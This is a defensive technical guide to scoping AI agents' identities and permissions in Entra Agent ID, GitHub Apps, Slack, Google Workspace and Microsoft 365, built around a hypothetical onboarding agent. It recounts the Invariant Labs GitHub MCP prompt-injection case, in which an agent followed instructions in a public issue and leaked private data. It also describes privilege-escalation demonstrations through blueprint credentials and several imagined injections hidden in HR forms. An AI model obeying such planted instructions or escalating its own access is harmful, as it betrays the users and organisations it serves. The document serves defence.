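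In Azure and Microsoft 365, an agent can receive three main kinds of permission. Entra roles cover the directory itself, such as its users and settings. Azure roles cover cloud resources. Microsoft Graph permissions cover mail, files, chats and directory records, which programs reach through the Microsoft Graph API.

Software could log in to Entra long before AI agents existed. When a developer registers an application, Entra creates an application object, which defines the app, and a service principal, which logs in and holds permissions in one tenant, as Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* explains. A managed identity, Azure's form of workload identity, is a service principal for something that runs in Azure, such as a virtual machine. Azure manages its credential. An agent can run under either an application's service principal or a managed identity, and many older ones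 do.

Entra Agent ID adds identities made for agents. It became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). In September, Microsoft began automatically moving agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents with little code, to the new identities.

### From the blueprint to the agent

A blueprint is a template for one kind of agent. It contains a description, the publisher's name and the credentials. Microsoft gives the example of a "Sales Assistant Agent" that several sales teams deploy separately, all from one blueprint.

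The blueprint principal represents the blueprint in one tenant and creates and removes agent identities there. A vendor can publish a blueprint to many customers, and each customer's tenant then has its own principal.

The agent identity is the account the agent works under. It holds the agent's permissions but has no password, key or certificate of its own. One blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, according to Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026).

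Some services accept only user accounts, so an agent identity can also have one agent user account. This account can have a mailbox and join Teams channels. It has no password either. Semperis, which sells identity security software, notes that nobody can later attach the account to a different agent.

### How agents inherit permissions

An administrator can grant a permission to one agent identity directly, or let every agent under a blueprint inherit it. Inheritance needs two settings. The blueprint must mark the permission as inheritable, and an administrator must grant it to the blueprint principal. If *G* is the set of permissions granted directly to the agent, *H* the set that the blueprint marks as inheritable and *P* the set granted to the principal, the agent's permissions are:

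*E = G ∪ (H ∩ P)*

Here is how this might work for the onboarding agent:

| Permission | Direct grant (*G*) | Inheritable (*H*) | Granted to the principal (*P*) | Does the agent have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send mail | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Read all user profiles | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read all groups | No | No | Yes | No |
| Read licence details | No | Yes | No | No |

A blueprint can mark all of an API's permissions as inheritable with the setting `allAllowed`. The setting grants no permissions by itself. But if an administrator later grants the principal a permission for that API, every agent under the blueprint gets it, including agents created afterward.

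Entra adds inherited permissions when it issues a token. The security company Compass Security found that these permissions don't appear on the agent identity itself. A reviewer who looked only there would wrongly conclude that the onboarding agent can't read user profiles. To find out what an agent may do, the reviewer also has to check the blueprint and its principal.

### One token request from start to finish

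Suppose the onboarding agent wants to look up Marta's manager in the directory. Because the agent identity has no credential, the agent's software has to start with the blueprint's:

1. The software logs in to Entra with the blueprint's credential and names the agent identity it wants to use.
2. Entra checks the credential and returns an exchange token, which is good only for requesting another token.
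3. The software contacts Entra again, this time as the agent identity. It presents the exchange token in place of a password and asks for access to Microsoft Graph.
4. Entra returns an access token that names the agent identity as its subject and lists its direct and inherited permissions.
5. The software sends the access token to Microsoft Graph with its request. Graph checks that the permissions cover reading a profile, and returns the manager's name.

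The access tokens in Compass's examples lasted 10 or 20 minutes. This short lifetime protects the company if a token leaks, but not if the blueprint's credential leaks, because a thief could then repeat the first four steps at any time.

The credential can be a client secret (a long random string), a certificate or a federated credential, which lets the blueprint authenticate using another identity. Semperis quotes Microsoft's warning against using client secrets in production. If the onboarding agent's software runs in Azure, the blueprint can use the software's managed identity to authenticate in step 1, so the company has no secret to store.

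### Three ways to log in

The steps above apply to an agent working on its own authority. Entra has two other login flows, and the token's subject depends on which flow the agent uses.

| Flow | Subject of the token | When it fits | Onboarding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own authority | The agent identity | Scheduled or automatic work | The HR system records Marta as a new hire |
| On behalf of a user | The user, with the agent as actor | A person asks for something within their own permissions | Ines asks it to share the payments folder |
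| Through its own user account | The agent user account | A service accepts only users | It needs a mailbox for newcomers' questions |

The second flow is Entra's form of delegation by token exchange. The chat page where Ines signed in supplies a token that represents her. The agent's software sends Entra this token and an exchange token, which it gets with the blueprint's credential as before. Entra returns a token for the service that holds the folder, and the agent can't exceed Ines's permissions there.

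The agent identity can't show Ines a consent screen. According to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator has to approve the delegated permissions beforehand as inheritable permissions of the blueprint. Other agents under the same blueprint also inherit them.

In the third flow, the software makes one more exchange, from the agent identity to its user account. The company should use this flow only where a service requires a user account, because the account adds access that the company has to track. For example, the account can join security groups and receive their permissions.

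The choice of flow also affects Conditional Access, Entra's rules for when to allow a login. A rule for the onboarding agent's identity doesn't apply when the agent acts for Ines, because she is the subject. A rule for all users covers Ines but not the agent's user account. A company that uses all three flows therefore needs rules for all three subjects. Applying these rules to agents requires a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents.

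An agent on Microsoft's platforms might not use any of these flows as intended. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) warns that a user with few permissions may call an agent that accesses another service as the person who built it. If Jonas built the agent and connected it under his own account, everyone who can talk to it may be using his administrator access.

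### Roles and permissions that agents can't hold

Entra has a permission ceiling that applies to every customer's agents, whereas on AWS and Google Cloud the company has to write its own. Microsoft's reason for the ceiling is that many powerful functions in Entra "assume a human administrator with careful intent", which is also why Jonas's login is unsuitable for an agent.

Agents can't hold the Global Administrator role, which controls the whole tenant, or the User Administrator or Privileged Role Administrator roles. They also can't join groups that can be assigned Entra roles. Microsoft blocks some Graph permissions for agents, including those to manage all applications, user accounts and role assignments, and even an administrator can't consent to them.

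Microsoft's January 2026 list also bars broad permissions over group membership, files and sites. The onboarding agent therefore can't have a single permission that lets it add people to any group in the company. It needs to be granted access to the payments team and folder individually, and Microsoft 365 allows such grants for single teams and sites.

Microsoft describes the roles that agents can still be given as lower-privileged, but they include Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator. The onboarding agent needs none of these three roles, which together would let it manage the company's mail, shared files and chats.

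Microsoft also originally barred agents from holding custom roles, which a company defines itself, but it has since lifted this restriction, according to EntraDiff's log. That should help careful administrators, since a custom role can be narrower than any built-in one.

### Gaps in the bars

Compass tested Agent ID for about two weeks and published its results in June 2026. It tried to assign an agent 1,041 permissions from 79 services. Entra blocked 97 and accepted 944. Most of the 944 are probably harmless, so the share accepted is a poor measure of safety, but Compass classed six of them as dangerous.

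Some of these six had much the same effect as permissions that Microsoft bars. An agent couldn't get the permission to manage all applications, but it could get another that let it update them and add credentials to them. Anyone controlling that agent could then log in as one of those applications. Another accepted permission let an agent assign Entra roles, so it could make someone else a Global Administrator even though it can't be one itself.

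Datadog found a similar gap in July. Agents could still receive permissions to change the login credentials of any user in the tenant, although Microsoft's list barred a broader permission that also allowed this. Semperis managed to assign agent user accounts 3 of the 32 roles that Entra marks as privileged, even though according to Microsoft's documentation these accounts can't hold privileged administrator roles. One of the three was Global Reader, which can read data across the directory and Microsoft 365.

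Compass met no restrictions on Azure roles for agents. An agent could even be an Owner, which gives it full control of Azure resources and lets it grant access to others. The company has to limit access itself by assigning the agent a role on only the resources it needs. For the onboarding agent, that could be a custom role that creates sandboxes, assigned on the one resource group (a container for Azure resources) that holds them.

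These gaps give an agent no power until an administrator grants one of the permissions, but the administrator can't assume a permission is safe just because Entra allowed it. Microsoft says its lists will change over time. Compass reports no response from Microsoft to its findings.

### Every agent under a blueprint shares its exposure

Compass's most serious finding follows from the design. Since only the blueprint has credentials, anyone who can use or add one can log in as every agent created from it. If *E₁* to *Eₙ* are the permissions of those agents, a stolen blueprint credential exposes:

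*E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ*

A stolen blueprint credential can expose 250 agent identities in each tenant, along with their user accounts, while a stolen credential for an ordinary app registration exposes one service principal in each tenant. A thief with the blueprint credential can also combine permissions that the company deliberately split among different agents.

Compass ran about 460 tests to find out who can change these objects, and 60 succeeded. A blueprint's owners and anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role could perform every action Compass tried on the blueprint, including adding a credential. Sponsors, the people accountable for an agent, could only add more sponsors.

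In one demonstration, Compass simulated an attacker who had taken over the account of a blueprint's owner. The attacker added a new secret to the blueprint, logged in as an agent that could assign roles, and used that agent to make the owner's account a Global Administrator. The owner might have been a developer whom nobody thought of as privileged.

Microsoft also lists AI Administrator among the roles that agents can hold. Combined with Compass's result, this suggests that an agent with that role might be able to take over every other agent whose blueprint is in the tenant. A company should treat any account with the role as an administrator account and should not assign the role to agents.

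The credential for a vendor's blueprint stays in the vendor's tenant. The customer can't see or replace it, and an attacker who breaks into the vendor can log in as the customer's agents. Datadog recommends that customers ask whether they can create their own version of the blueprint instead.

An attacker may also pose as a vendor. In another demonstration, Compass sent an administrator a link to a malicious blueprint with a harmless-sounding name. Once the administrator approved the blueprint and its permissions, the attacker could create agents in the victim's tenant and use those permissions. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) examined this kind of attack in November and concluded that Agent ID inherits many of the weaknesses of ordinary Entra applications.

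### What Microsoft has changed since

Microsoft has fully fixed one flaw, which let an Agent ID Administrator become the owner of service principals unrelated to agents, add a credential and log in as them. In a demonstration, this gave access to a service principal with the Global Administrator role. Silverfort discovered the flaw in February 2026 and reported it on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed on 9 April that the fix had reached all customers.

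Another change makes malicious blueprints less useful to attackers. Compass had found that every blueprint principal could create new agents, even if no administrator had granted it permission to do so. In *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation*, Nair (2026) reported that Microsoft would require an explicit grant of that permission from 4 November and expected to finish the rollout by the end of the month. An attacker could still try to get an administrator to approve this permission along with the others.

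The other gaps seem to have lasted longer. *Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026), published on 5 November, still listed incomplete permission blocks and the lack of limits on Azure roles among four paths from an agent to control of a tenant. The blueprint has power over its agents by design, so a company has to manage that risk itself.

Since November, Microsoft has also let ordinary users create blueprints unless an administrator turns the option off, a change that *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (Redmond, 2026) explained beforehand. A new blueprint has no access to company data. But if an employee owns one for a small experiment and an administrator later grants its agents more permissions, anyone who gets into that employee's account can reach all of those agents. The onboarding agent's company should turn the option off, or at least check who owns a blueprint before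 granting its agents any permissions.

Several useful controls, including rules that disable inactive agents, are still in preview, so customers can try them before Microsoft finishes them. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends just-in-time access to agents, so that an agent could hold a powerful role only while it needs the role. In July, Datadog noted that Microsoft's automatic detection of risky agents was offline.

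### One blueprint or several for the onboarding agent

Suppose the company has two more agents. An invoice agent reads the mailbox that suppliers write to, and a holiday agent answers questions about leave. All three could share a blueprint, or each could have its own.

| | One shared blueprint | Three blueprints |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen blueprint credential exposes | All three agents | One agent |
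| An inheritable permission reaches | All three agents | One agent |
| A blueprint's owner can log in as | All three agents | One agent |
| Disabling a blueprint stops | All three agents | One agent |
| Credentials to protect | One | Three |

If the agents shared a blueprint, someone who stole the holiday agent's credential could open sandboxes and read supplier invoices, even though the holiday agent itself can do neither. Agents could also gain permissions that nobody intended them to have. For Ines's request, the permission to share folders has to be inheritable, so the holiday agent would inherit it too. It could then share folders for anyone who asked, within that person's own permissions.

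Bertram recommends one blueprint per trust boundary and one identity per agent. A trust boundary separates things that shouldn't be able to harm each other. These three agents do different jobs with different data, so each should have its own blueprint. The extra work is modest, especially if managed identities replace stored secrets.

A shared blueprint makes more sense for copies of the same agent. If the company ran one onboarding agent for Lisbon and another for Berlin, both would need the same kinds of permission, and an administrator could update or disable them together. Each would still have its own identity, with an Azure role only for its own office's sandboxes. A stolen blueprint credential would expose both offices, so a company that couldn't accept that risk would need two blueprints here too.

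Separate blueprints help only if their credentials and owners are separate too. If all three secrets are in one configuration file, an attacker who copies the file can act as all three agents. The same is true if one developer owns all the blueprints and an attacker takes over that developer's account.

The test version of the onboarding agent should also have its own blueprint. Developers need to change its credentials freely while they work. If both versions shared a blueprint, anyone who could change those credentials could also log in as the agent that handles real employees.

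## GitHub: apps in place of personal tokens

GitHub's closest counterpart to an Entra agent identity is a GitHub App, an identity that lets software act under its own name. A company's shared GitHub account is called an organisation, and its owners choose which repositories an App can reach. A quicker option is a personal access token, a string that an employee creates and a program uses in place of the employee's password. If Jonas is an owner of the organisation and gives the onboarding agent such a token, the agent may be able to do almost anything there that he can.

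### Four ways for an agent to log in

Personal tokens come in two kinds, classic and fine-grained. A company can also create a machine user, an ordinary GitHub user account that only a program uses.

| | Classic token | Fine-grained token | Machine user | GitHub App |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the actor is | The employee | The employee | The machine account | The App |
| Repositories | All that the employee can access | Selected ones, under one owner | Those the account can access, or fewer with a fine-grained token | Selected ones |
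| Actions | Broad scopes | Specific permissions | Depends on the account's role and its token | Specific permissions |
| Lifetime of the credential | No limit unless someone sets one | Up to 366 days by default in an organisation | The same as its token's | One hour for a token, no limit for the private key |
| When the employee leaves | Loses access | Loses access | Keeps working | Keeps working |

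GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a personal token can never do more than its owner. A token with the scope `admin:org` gives no administrative access unless its owner is an organisation owner. Jonas is an organisation owner, so that scope would be dangerous on his token. A classic token also covers every repository he can access in all his organisations, as well as his personal ones.

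A fine-grained token is much better because Jonas could limit it to one repository and a few permissions, and the organisation can require approval before it works. GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024) describes a default lifetime limit of 366 days, which an organisation can change. But the log would still show Jonas as the actor, and GitHub warns that automation built on a personal token could break when the token's owner loses access.

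A machine user has its own name in the log and doesn't depend on Jonas's employment. However, it takes up a paid seat, which an App doesn't, and someone has to manage its password and tokens. An older edition of GitHub's *About apps* advised against using a shared personal account as a bot.

GitLab, a competing service, has a built-in version of the machine user, called a service account. It can't log in to the website and doesn't take up a paid seat. It gets access as a person would, by joining groups and projects with a role, and it still uses personal access tokens.

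### From registration to a one-hour token

To set up an App for the onboarding agent, the company would go through these steps:

1. An organisation owner registers the App and makes it private, so that no other account can install it.
2. The owner selects the App's permissions. GitHub's reference pages list the permission that each API call needs.
3. The owner installs the App on the organisation and selects the repositories it can reach.
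4. When a run starts, the agent's software creates a JSON Web Token and signs it with the App's private key. According to GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)*, it contains the App's ID, the time and an expiry no more than 10 minutes ahead.
5. GitHub finds the App's public key, checks the signature and returns an installation token, which expires after an hour.
6. The software sends the installation token with each call to GitHub.

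At step 5, the software can ask for less than the App is allowed. To edit a page in one repository, it could send this:

```json
{
  "repositories": ["welcome-page"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
}
```

According to GitHub, the request can name up to 500 repositories. If the software doesn't specify repositories or permissions, the token covers every repository in the installation and has all of the App's permissions. The request can't add access that the App lacks. Restricting the token this way, like using a session policy on AWS, limits the model but not an attacker who controls the software. The software can also revoke the token when the run ends, rather than leave it valid for the rest of the hour.

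In 2026, installation tokens grew from 40 characters to about 520. GitHub (2026) advises companies to check any filter that removes secrets from logs, since one written for the old format could miss live tokens.

When Ines asks the agent for something, the App should use a user access token instead of its installation token. With the installation token, the App could become a confused deputy, meaning it could do things for Ines that she isn't allowed to do herself. GitHub limits a user access token to what both the App and the user may do, and attributes the action to both. The token expires after eight hours if the company keeps expiry switched on.

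An App's access can grow after installation. New permissions take effect only when an organisation owner approves them, but new repositories may not need an owner's approval. Since October, a repository's administrator can add it to an App that the organisation has already installed. GitHub (2026) reasons that this doesn't increase the App's organisation-level access. But it gives the agent access to another repository, so the company should use the setting that lets only owners add repositories.

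An App can also have broad access. In October, GitHub (2026) let all customers install Apps across an enterprise, which can contain many organisations. Such an App can have permission to change two-factor login requirements and the list of network addresses that may connect, so an agent with those permissions effectively has an administrator account.

An agent may also use language models through Copilot, GitHub's AI service. In a preview that GitHub (2026) announced in October, an agent can send requests to the models as an App, without a signed-in user's credentials. Owners can stop these requests by suspending or uninstalling the App.

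### The onboarding agent's permissions

Suppose the company gives the onboarding agent a second task on GitHub, adding each newcomer's name to the welcome page. The agent saves its edit on a branch, a separate line of changes within the repository. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch into the main one. Besides the basic read access that GitHub gives every App, it needs three permissions:

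| Permission | Level | Where it applies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Write | The whole organisation | Add Marta to the payments team |
| Contents | Write | `welcome-page` | Save the edit on a branch |
| Pull requests | Write | `welcome-page` | Propose the edit |

The agent's software should request a separate token for each task. The token for the welcome page then has no permission to manage teams, so if the agent follows instructions hidden in a comment on the page's repository, it can't use that token to add anyone to a team.

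The Members permission is too broad for the other task, adding Marta to the payments team. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for team members* lists it for adding and removing members of any team. The call that adds Marta can also make her a maintainer, who can add other people. An instruction hidden in an HR form could therefore lead the agent to add a newcomer to the team that runs the company's live services.

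GitHub has split at least one other overly broad permission. Until October, an App that needed to create repositories also received permission to delete and transfer them. It can now receive permission only to create them. For team membership, the company has to add the missing limit itself, which it can do in a few ways.

Team synchronisation, a feature of GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan, copies a team's membership from a group at the company's identity provider. GitHub then rejects changes to that team made through the API. The agent could add Marta to the payments group at the identity provider, and the App wouldn't need the Members permission. The agent would instead need permission to manage the group at the identity provider, so this helps only if it can manage that group and no others, and if the group doesn't also give access to the payroll system.

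Without synchronisation, the company can put a small program between the agent and GitHub and keep the App's private key there, where the agent can't access it. The program's only tool accepts a username. The program then looks up the person's department in the HR system, picks the team from a fixed list and always sets the role to `member`. The model can't choose a different team because the tool has no input for a team.

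A machine user can have narrower access than an App here. GitHub lets a team maintainer add organisation members to the team. If the company makes a machine user the maintainer of the payments team and gives it no other role, its token can't add anyone to a different team, because a token can't have more access than its owner. But the machine user could still remove people from the payments team, and it couldn't add Marta until she had joined the organisation.

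Synchronisation is the best choice for a company that already pays for it, because it removes the permission from the agent's App. The small program suits most other companies. A machine user makes sense only if the agent looks after one or two teams, because each additional team adds to what a single long-lived token can change.

### Branch rules and human review

The Contents permission covers every branch in the repository. Without further limits, the agent could change the main branch directly, and the automated job would copy its edit to the live page. A branch rule can require a pull request and an approving review before any change reaches the main branch. The company has to apply this rule to the App and keep the App off the list of identities that may bypass it.

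The reviewer should be a person. If the agent reviewed its own change, the same model would be judging it, possibly after reading the same injected text that caused the mistake. GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it, but it can only compare accounts, so an agent that opened a pull request as an App and had also found Jonas's token could approve the change as Jonas.

The person who requested the change isn't an independent reviewer either. If Ines could tell the agent what to write and then approve it, she could put a change on the live page without anyone else seeing it. GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval towards the number of approvals required when its own coding agent, Copilot, makes the change. It describes this rule only for Copilot, so a company shouldn't assume that the rule covers an App it has built.

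A company can get a similar effect with a branch rule that requires approval from code owners, the people or teams that a `CODEOWNERS` file lists as responsible for particular files. If the communications team owns the welcome page and Ines isn't on that team, she can't approve her own request. With about one new hire a week, the extra review would take a few minutes.

### How GitHub limits its own coding agent

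Copilot cloud agent is GitHub's own coding agent. A developer assigns it a task, and it writes the code on a remote machine. GitHub lists several limits that don't depend on the model's judgment:

- Only people with write access to the repository can start the agent, and it never sees comments from anyone else.
- It can push changes to one branch, either a new one whose name begins with `copilot/` or the branch of the pull request where someone called it.
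- It can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own draft as ready for review.
- Automated jobs don't run on its code until a person with write access approves them, unless an administrator has switched this off.
- A firewall restricts its access to the internet.

The agent also has access only to the repository where it is working, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*. Each change it saves names Copilot as the author and the developer as co-author, so an investigator can see both, and links to the session's log.

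GitHub removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, from issues and comments before the agent reads them. This makes it harder to give the agent instructions that a human reader wouldn't notice. Visible instructions still reach the agent if their author has write access.

The onboarding agent doesn't get these limits automatically, but the company can copy most of them. Although App permissions can't confine an agent to one branch, branch rules can come close by blocking the App from every branch whose name doesn't start with `onboarding/`. GitHub applies branch rules to Copilot as it does to human developers.

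GitHub also sells a way to build agents with some of this separation. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes agents that run inside GitHub's automated jobs with read-only access by default. Separate jobs with their own permissions make the changes. An agent that reads a stranger's bug report therefore doesn't need a credential that can change code. The protection doesn't cover workflows that give the agent direct write access or add custom jobs.

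### The App's private key

The App's private key is more valuable to a thief than any token, because it doesn't expire and works for every account where the App is installed. Although the company requests narrow tokens, a thief with the key can request one with all of the App's permissions. An App can have up to 25 keys, and a thief needs only one, so the company should delete those it no longer uses.

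GitHub recommends storing the key in a vault that can sign with it but never releases it. At step 4, the onboarding agent's software would send the text to the vault and get back a signature. The software could log in to the vault with its workload identity. An attacker who took over the software could still get the vault to sign requests, but couldn't copy the key and keep using it after the company shut them out.

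Most people pay little attention to this advice, according to Wilcox (2026), because many tutorials teach the simplest method, which is to download the key as a file and load it into the program. Copies of the key then end up in servers' memory, on developers' laptops and in build systems' stored secrets.

The key may eventually become unnecessary. In October, GitHub said it was planning workload federation for Apps. If this works like the arrangement that lets a GitHub job take on an AWS role, the onboarding agent could prove its identity to GitHub with a short-lived document from its own platform.

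### Jobs that run the agent's code

Workflow files define a repository's automated jobs, which may have access to secrets or cloud roles that an agent doesn't have. An agent that can edit these files could write a job that uses that access for other purposes.

GitHub requires a separate permission, `workflows`, to edit workflow files, and the onboarding agent's App should not have it. Developers can easily grant it by accident. GitHub publishes ready-made links for creating common kinds of token, and the one for updating code and opening pull requests includes `workflows`. In that link's description, GitHub tells developers to remove the permission if they don't need it.

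Withholding the permission doesn't stop an agent from changing what a job runs. Jobs often run scripts from the same repository, for example to test a page before publishing it. An agent that can write to the repository's contents can edit such a script on its own branch, and a job that runs on that branch would run the edited version. GitHub warns that if a company lets jobs run on Copilot's code without approval, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or access to its secrets.

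The company should therefore keep secrets out of jobs that run on unreviewed branches, and require code owners to approve changes to workflow files and the scripts those files run. The trust policy for the AWS role used to publish the welcome page already accepts only jobs on the main branch, so a job on the agent's branch can't assume the role.

### The Invariant Labs demonstration

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed how an agent with access to both public and private repositories could leak private data. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the test, which used the chat application Claude Desktop with Anthropic's model Claude 4 Opus. The researchers connected it through GitHub's MCP server to a GitHub account that had several private repositories and a public one containing a simple game.

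Anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers posted one that contained instructions for the agent. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it followed the instructions and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the user's salary, plans to move to South America and details of private projects.

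heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because the MCP server used the user's account. The attack didn't depend on a bug in the server. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

A fine-grained token or App installation limited to the public repository would have prevented this leak, because the agent could not have read the private ones. A classic token that covers private repositories can't be limited to selected ones. Selecting only the private repositories would have given weaker protection, because fine-grained tokens can always read public repositories and the agent could still have read the malicious issue. It could not have opened the public pull request, but it might have found another way to send the data out.

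Some agents need access to both public and private repositories, for instance to fix a bug in public code that a private product also uses. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, and offers software that enforces this. It argues that ordinary token permissions are often too rigid for agents. That objection is fair for a personal token that someone sets up once and uses for every task, but an App can request a new token for each run. The software around the model can name one repository in that request before the model reads anything. Each run also needs a new conversation, because otherwise the agent could copy private text from one repository into a pull request on another.

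## Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and Atlassian: limiting OAuth apps

Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and Atlassian's products hold a company's messages, mail, documents and task lists. An agent usually connects to them as an OAuth app, a program that a user or administrator has authorized to use the company's data. Many permissions in these suites cover every file or mailbox unless an administrator sets a further limit elsewhere, whereas an owner can limit a GitHub App to selected repositories when installing it.

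### What installing an app grants

Once someone approves the scopes an app requests, the app's vendor receives an access token and often a refresh token, which can renew access long after that person has closed the browser. The vendor stores these tokens on its own servers, so anyone who breaks into those servers may be able to read its customers' data. Google's *M-Trends 2026* reports that attackers get past standard defences by collecting long-lived OAuth tokens.

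An administrator can approve an app for everyone, while an employee's approval covers only what that employee can access. Even that often includes a lot that colleagues have shared.

By default, any Google Workspace user can sign in to any third-party app and give it whatever access to their own data it requests, according to Google. An administrator can change this by giving an app one of four settings:

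- Trusted apps can use all Google Workspace services.
- Limited apps can use only the services that the administrator hasn't restricted.
- Apps set to "Specific Google data" can request only the scopes that the administrator lists.
- Blocked apps get no Google data.

The "Specific Google data" setting suits an agent best because the agent can't gain another scope later just by asking a user. The administrator can also stop employees from approving apps that have no setting yet and let them request access instead.

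The other products divide approval between users and administrators differently. Some Slack workspaces require an administrator to approve app installations (Jain, 2026, *How to Get a Slack Bot Token*). In Microsoft 365, users can approve some permissions for their own data, but only an administrator can approve permissions that an app uses without a signed-in user.

### A narrow verb over a whole company

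The name of a scope usually combines an action with a type of data, such as "read files". It often leaves out which files. Google offers these two scopes, among others, to apps that work with documents:

| Scope | What the app may do | Which files | Google's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `drive.readonly` | See and download | All the user's Drive files | Restricted |
| `drive.file` | See, edit, create and delete | Only the files used with the app | Non-sensitive |

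The read-only scope has a stricter label than `drive.file`, even though `drive.file` allows deletion. An app that can read every file can copy a salary spreadsheet or a saved password. An app with `drive.file` could ruin the documents a user selected for it in the Google Picker, a file-selection window, but it couldn't open any others. When Google reviews an app, it may recommend narrower scopes than the developer requested, according to its *Requesting Minimum Scopes*.

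The gap widens when a permission covers all users. *Smart Mailbox*, a set-up guide for a product that reads incoming email, warns that granting Microsoft's `Mail.Read` permission to an app that runs without a signed-in user gives the app access to every mailbox in the company.

Suppose a company has 400 personal mailboxes and one shared helpdesk mailbox, and counts each permitted action on each mailbox as one pair:

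| Grant | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Read every mailbox | 1 × 401 = 401 |
| Read the helpdesk mailbox and send from it | 2 × 1 = 2 |

Some pairs are more harmful than others, since one forged message can do more damage than a hundred stolen newsletters. But an administrator who removes "send" and leaves all 401 mailboxes open still grants far more access than a helpdesk agent needs.

### Slack: bot tokens and user tokens

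A Slack app has no access until someone grants it scopes, as Slack's *Scopes* explains. Bot scopes let the app act as itself, while user scopes let it act for a person. The onboarding agent posts under its own name if `chat:write` is granted as a bot scope, but as whoever authorized it if `chat:write` is granted as a user scope.

Ussery (2026), in *Bot and user tokens explained*, describes the resulting tokens:

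| | Bot token | User token |
|---|---|---|
| Name on the agent's messages | The app's | The person's |
| Conversations it can read, with the right scopes | Those the bot belongs to | Those the person can see |
| When that person's account closes | Keeps working | Stops working |

If Jonas authorized the onboarding agent with user scopes for reading messages, the agent could read his private channels. A bot token avoids this, and Ussery recommends it for most purposes. The company should use one from the start, because switching from user tokens later requires every user to authorize the app again.

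A scope for inviting people doesn't specify which channels it covers, but Slack lets a bot invite people only to channels it belongs to. An administrator can give the agent's bot this scope and add it only to the announcements, newcomers and payments channels. The agent then can't add Marta to the finance team's private channel.

This limit is easy to weaken. The `channels:join` scope lets a bot join public channels on its own, and `chat:write.public` lets it post in public channels it hasn't joined. The onboarding agent needs neither scope. Channel members can also usually add a bot, so it may gain access to more channels without an administrator's involvement.

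A bot with permission to invite people to a private Slack channel can also expose the channel's earlier messages by inviting the wrong person, even if the bot can't read them itself, because anyone who joins can read them. If a colleague had added the onboarding agent to the finance channel, text hidden in an HR form could lead the agent to invite a new hire there. The software around the model should therefore take the channels from a fixed list for each department and reject any others.

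### Google Workspace: consent, a shared folder or every user

The onboarding agent could gain access to the newcomers' folder in Google Drive in three ways:

| | A user's consent | A shared folder | Domain-wide delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The user, if company settings allow it | Someone who may share the folder | A super administrator |
| What the agent can open | The user's files, within its scopes | That folder | Every user's files, within its scopes |
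| Identity that Drive checks | The user | The service account | Whichever user the agent names |

A user's consent works for requests like Ines's. If the agent also used her token for its scheduled runs, those runs would depend on her account, and the agent could open her other files.

For those runs, an employee can share the folder with a service account through its email address, as they would with a colleague. Conveyor's *Sharing Files with Your Google Drive Service Account* tells customers to do this and to choose the "Viewer" level. Even if the agent's token has a scope for all of Drive, the agent can open only what the account can open.

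The onboarding agent needs more than Viewer access because it has to share the folder with Marta. Drive has no role that allows only sharing. An editor can normally share a folder, but can also read and change its contents. The company should therefore keep only welcome material in this folder, and nothing about pay or individual employees.

#### What domain-wide delegation adds

Domain-wide delegation lets a service account act as any user in the company. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* describes the set-up. A super administrator, who has full control of the company's Google Workspace, enters the service account's ID and a list of scopes. If the company has switched on multi-party approval, another super administrator must approve this. Users see no consent screen.

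To get access, the agent's software signs a request that names a user, and Google returns a token for that user. If the company approves the full Drive scope so that the agent can share one folder as the folder's owner, the agent could also name the chief financial officer and open the salary files. Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* confirms that scopes restrict the types of data the service account can access but not the users it can impersonate.

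The arrangement also lets anyone who can create keys or tokens for the service account in Google Cloud act as any Workspace user, within the account's scopes. A developer with no administrative role in Google Workspace might therefore be able to read the whole company's files. Google advises companies to keep such accounts in a separate cloud project, let few people edit that project and avoid downloadable keys.

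Some programs need domain-wide delegation. A migration tool has to open everyone's files to copy them to another service, and a company can remove the delegation when the copying ends. Google also gives the example of an internal app that adds events to users' calendars. The onboarding agent doesn't need delegation even for a welcome meeting, because it can send Marta an invitation from its own calendar. Google recommends avoiding domain-wide delegation when direct access or a user's consent would work, and the shared folder gives the agent direct access.

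### Microsoft 365: selected sites, teams and mailboxes

Microsoft 365 keeps shared files in SharePoint, which divides them into sites. Practical 365, a website for Microsoft administrators, warns in *Restrict App Access to SharePoint Online Sites* that permissions such as `Sites.ReadWrite.All` give an app free access to every site.

The alternative is `Sites.Selected`, which doesn't let an app open any site at first, as HANDS ON tek's *SharePoint* (2021) explains. An administrator then chooses the sites and sets an access level for each app, according to Microsoft's *Updates on controlling app specific access on specific SharePoint sites (Sites.Selected)* (2022). If the administrator forgets to add a site, the agent gets an error instead of too much access.

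A site may still contain more than the task requires, so Microsoft offers similar permissions for single lists, list items and files. Their names can mislead because SharePoint treats every file as a list item. An app with the permission for selected list items can therefore also open files that an administrator has selected for it, while the permission for selected files doesn't cover other kinds of list item.

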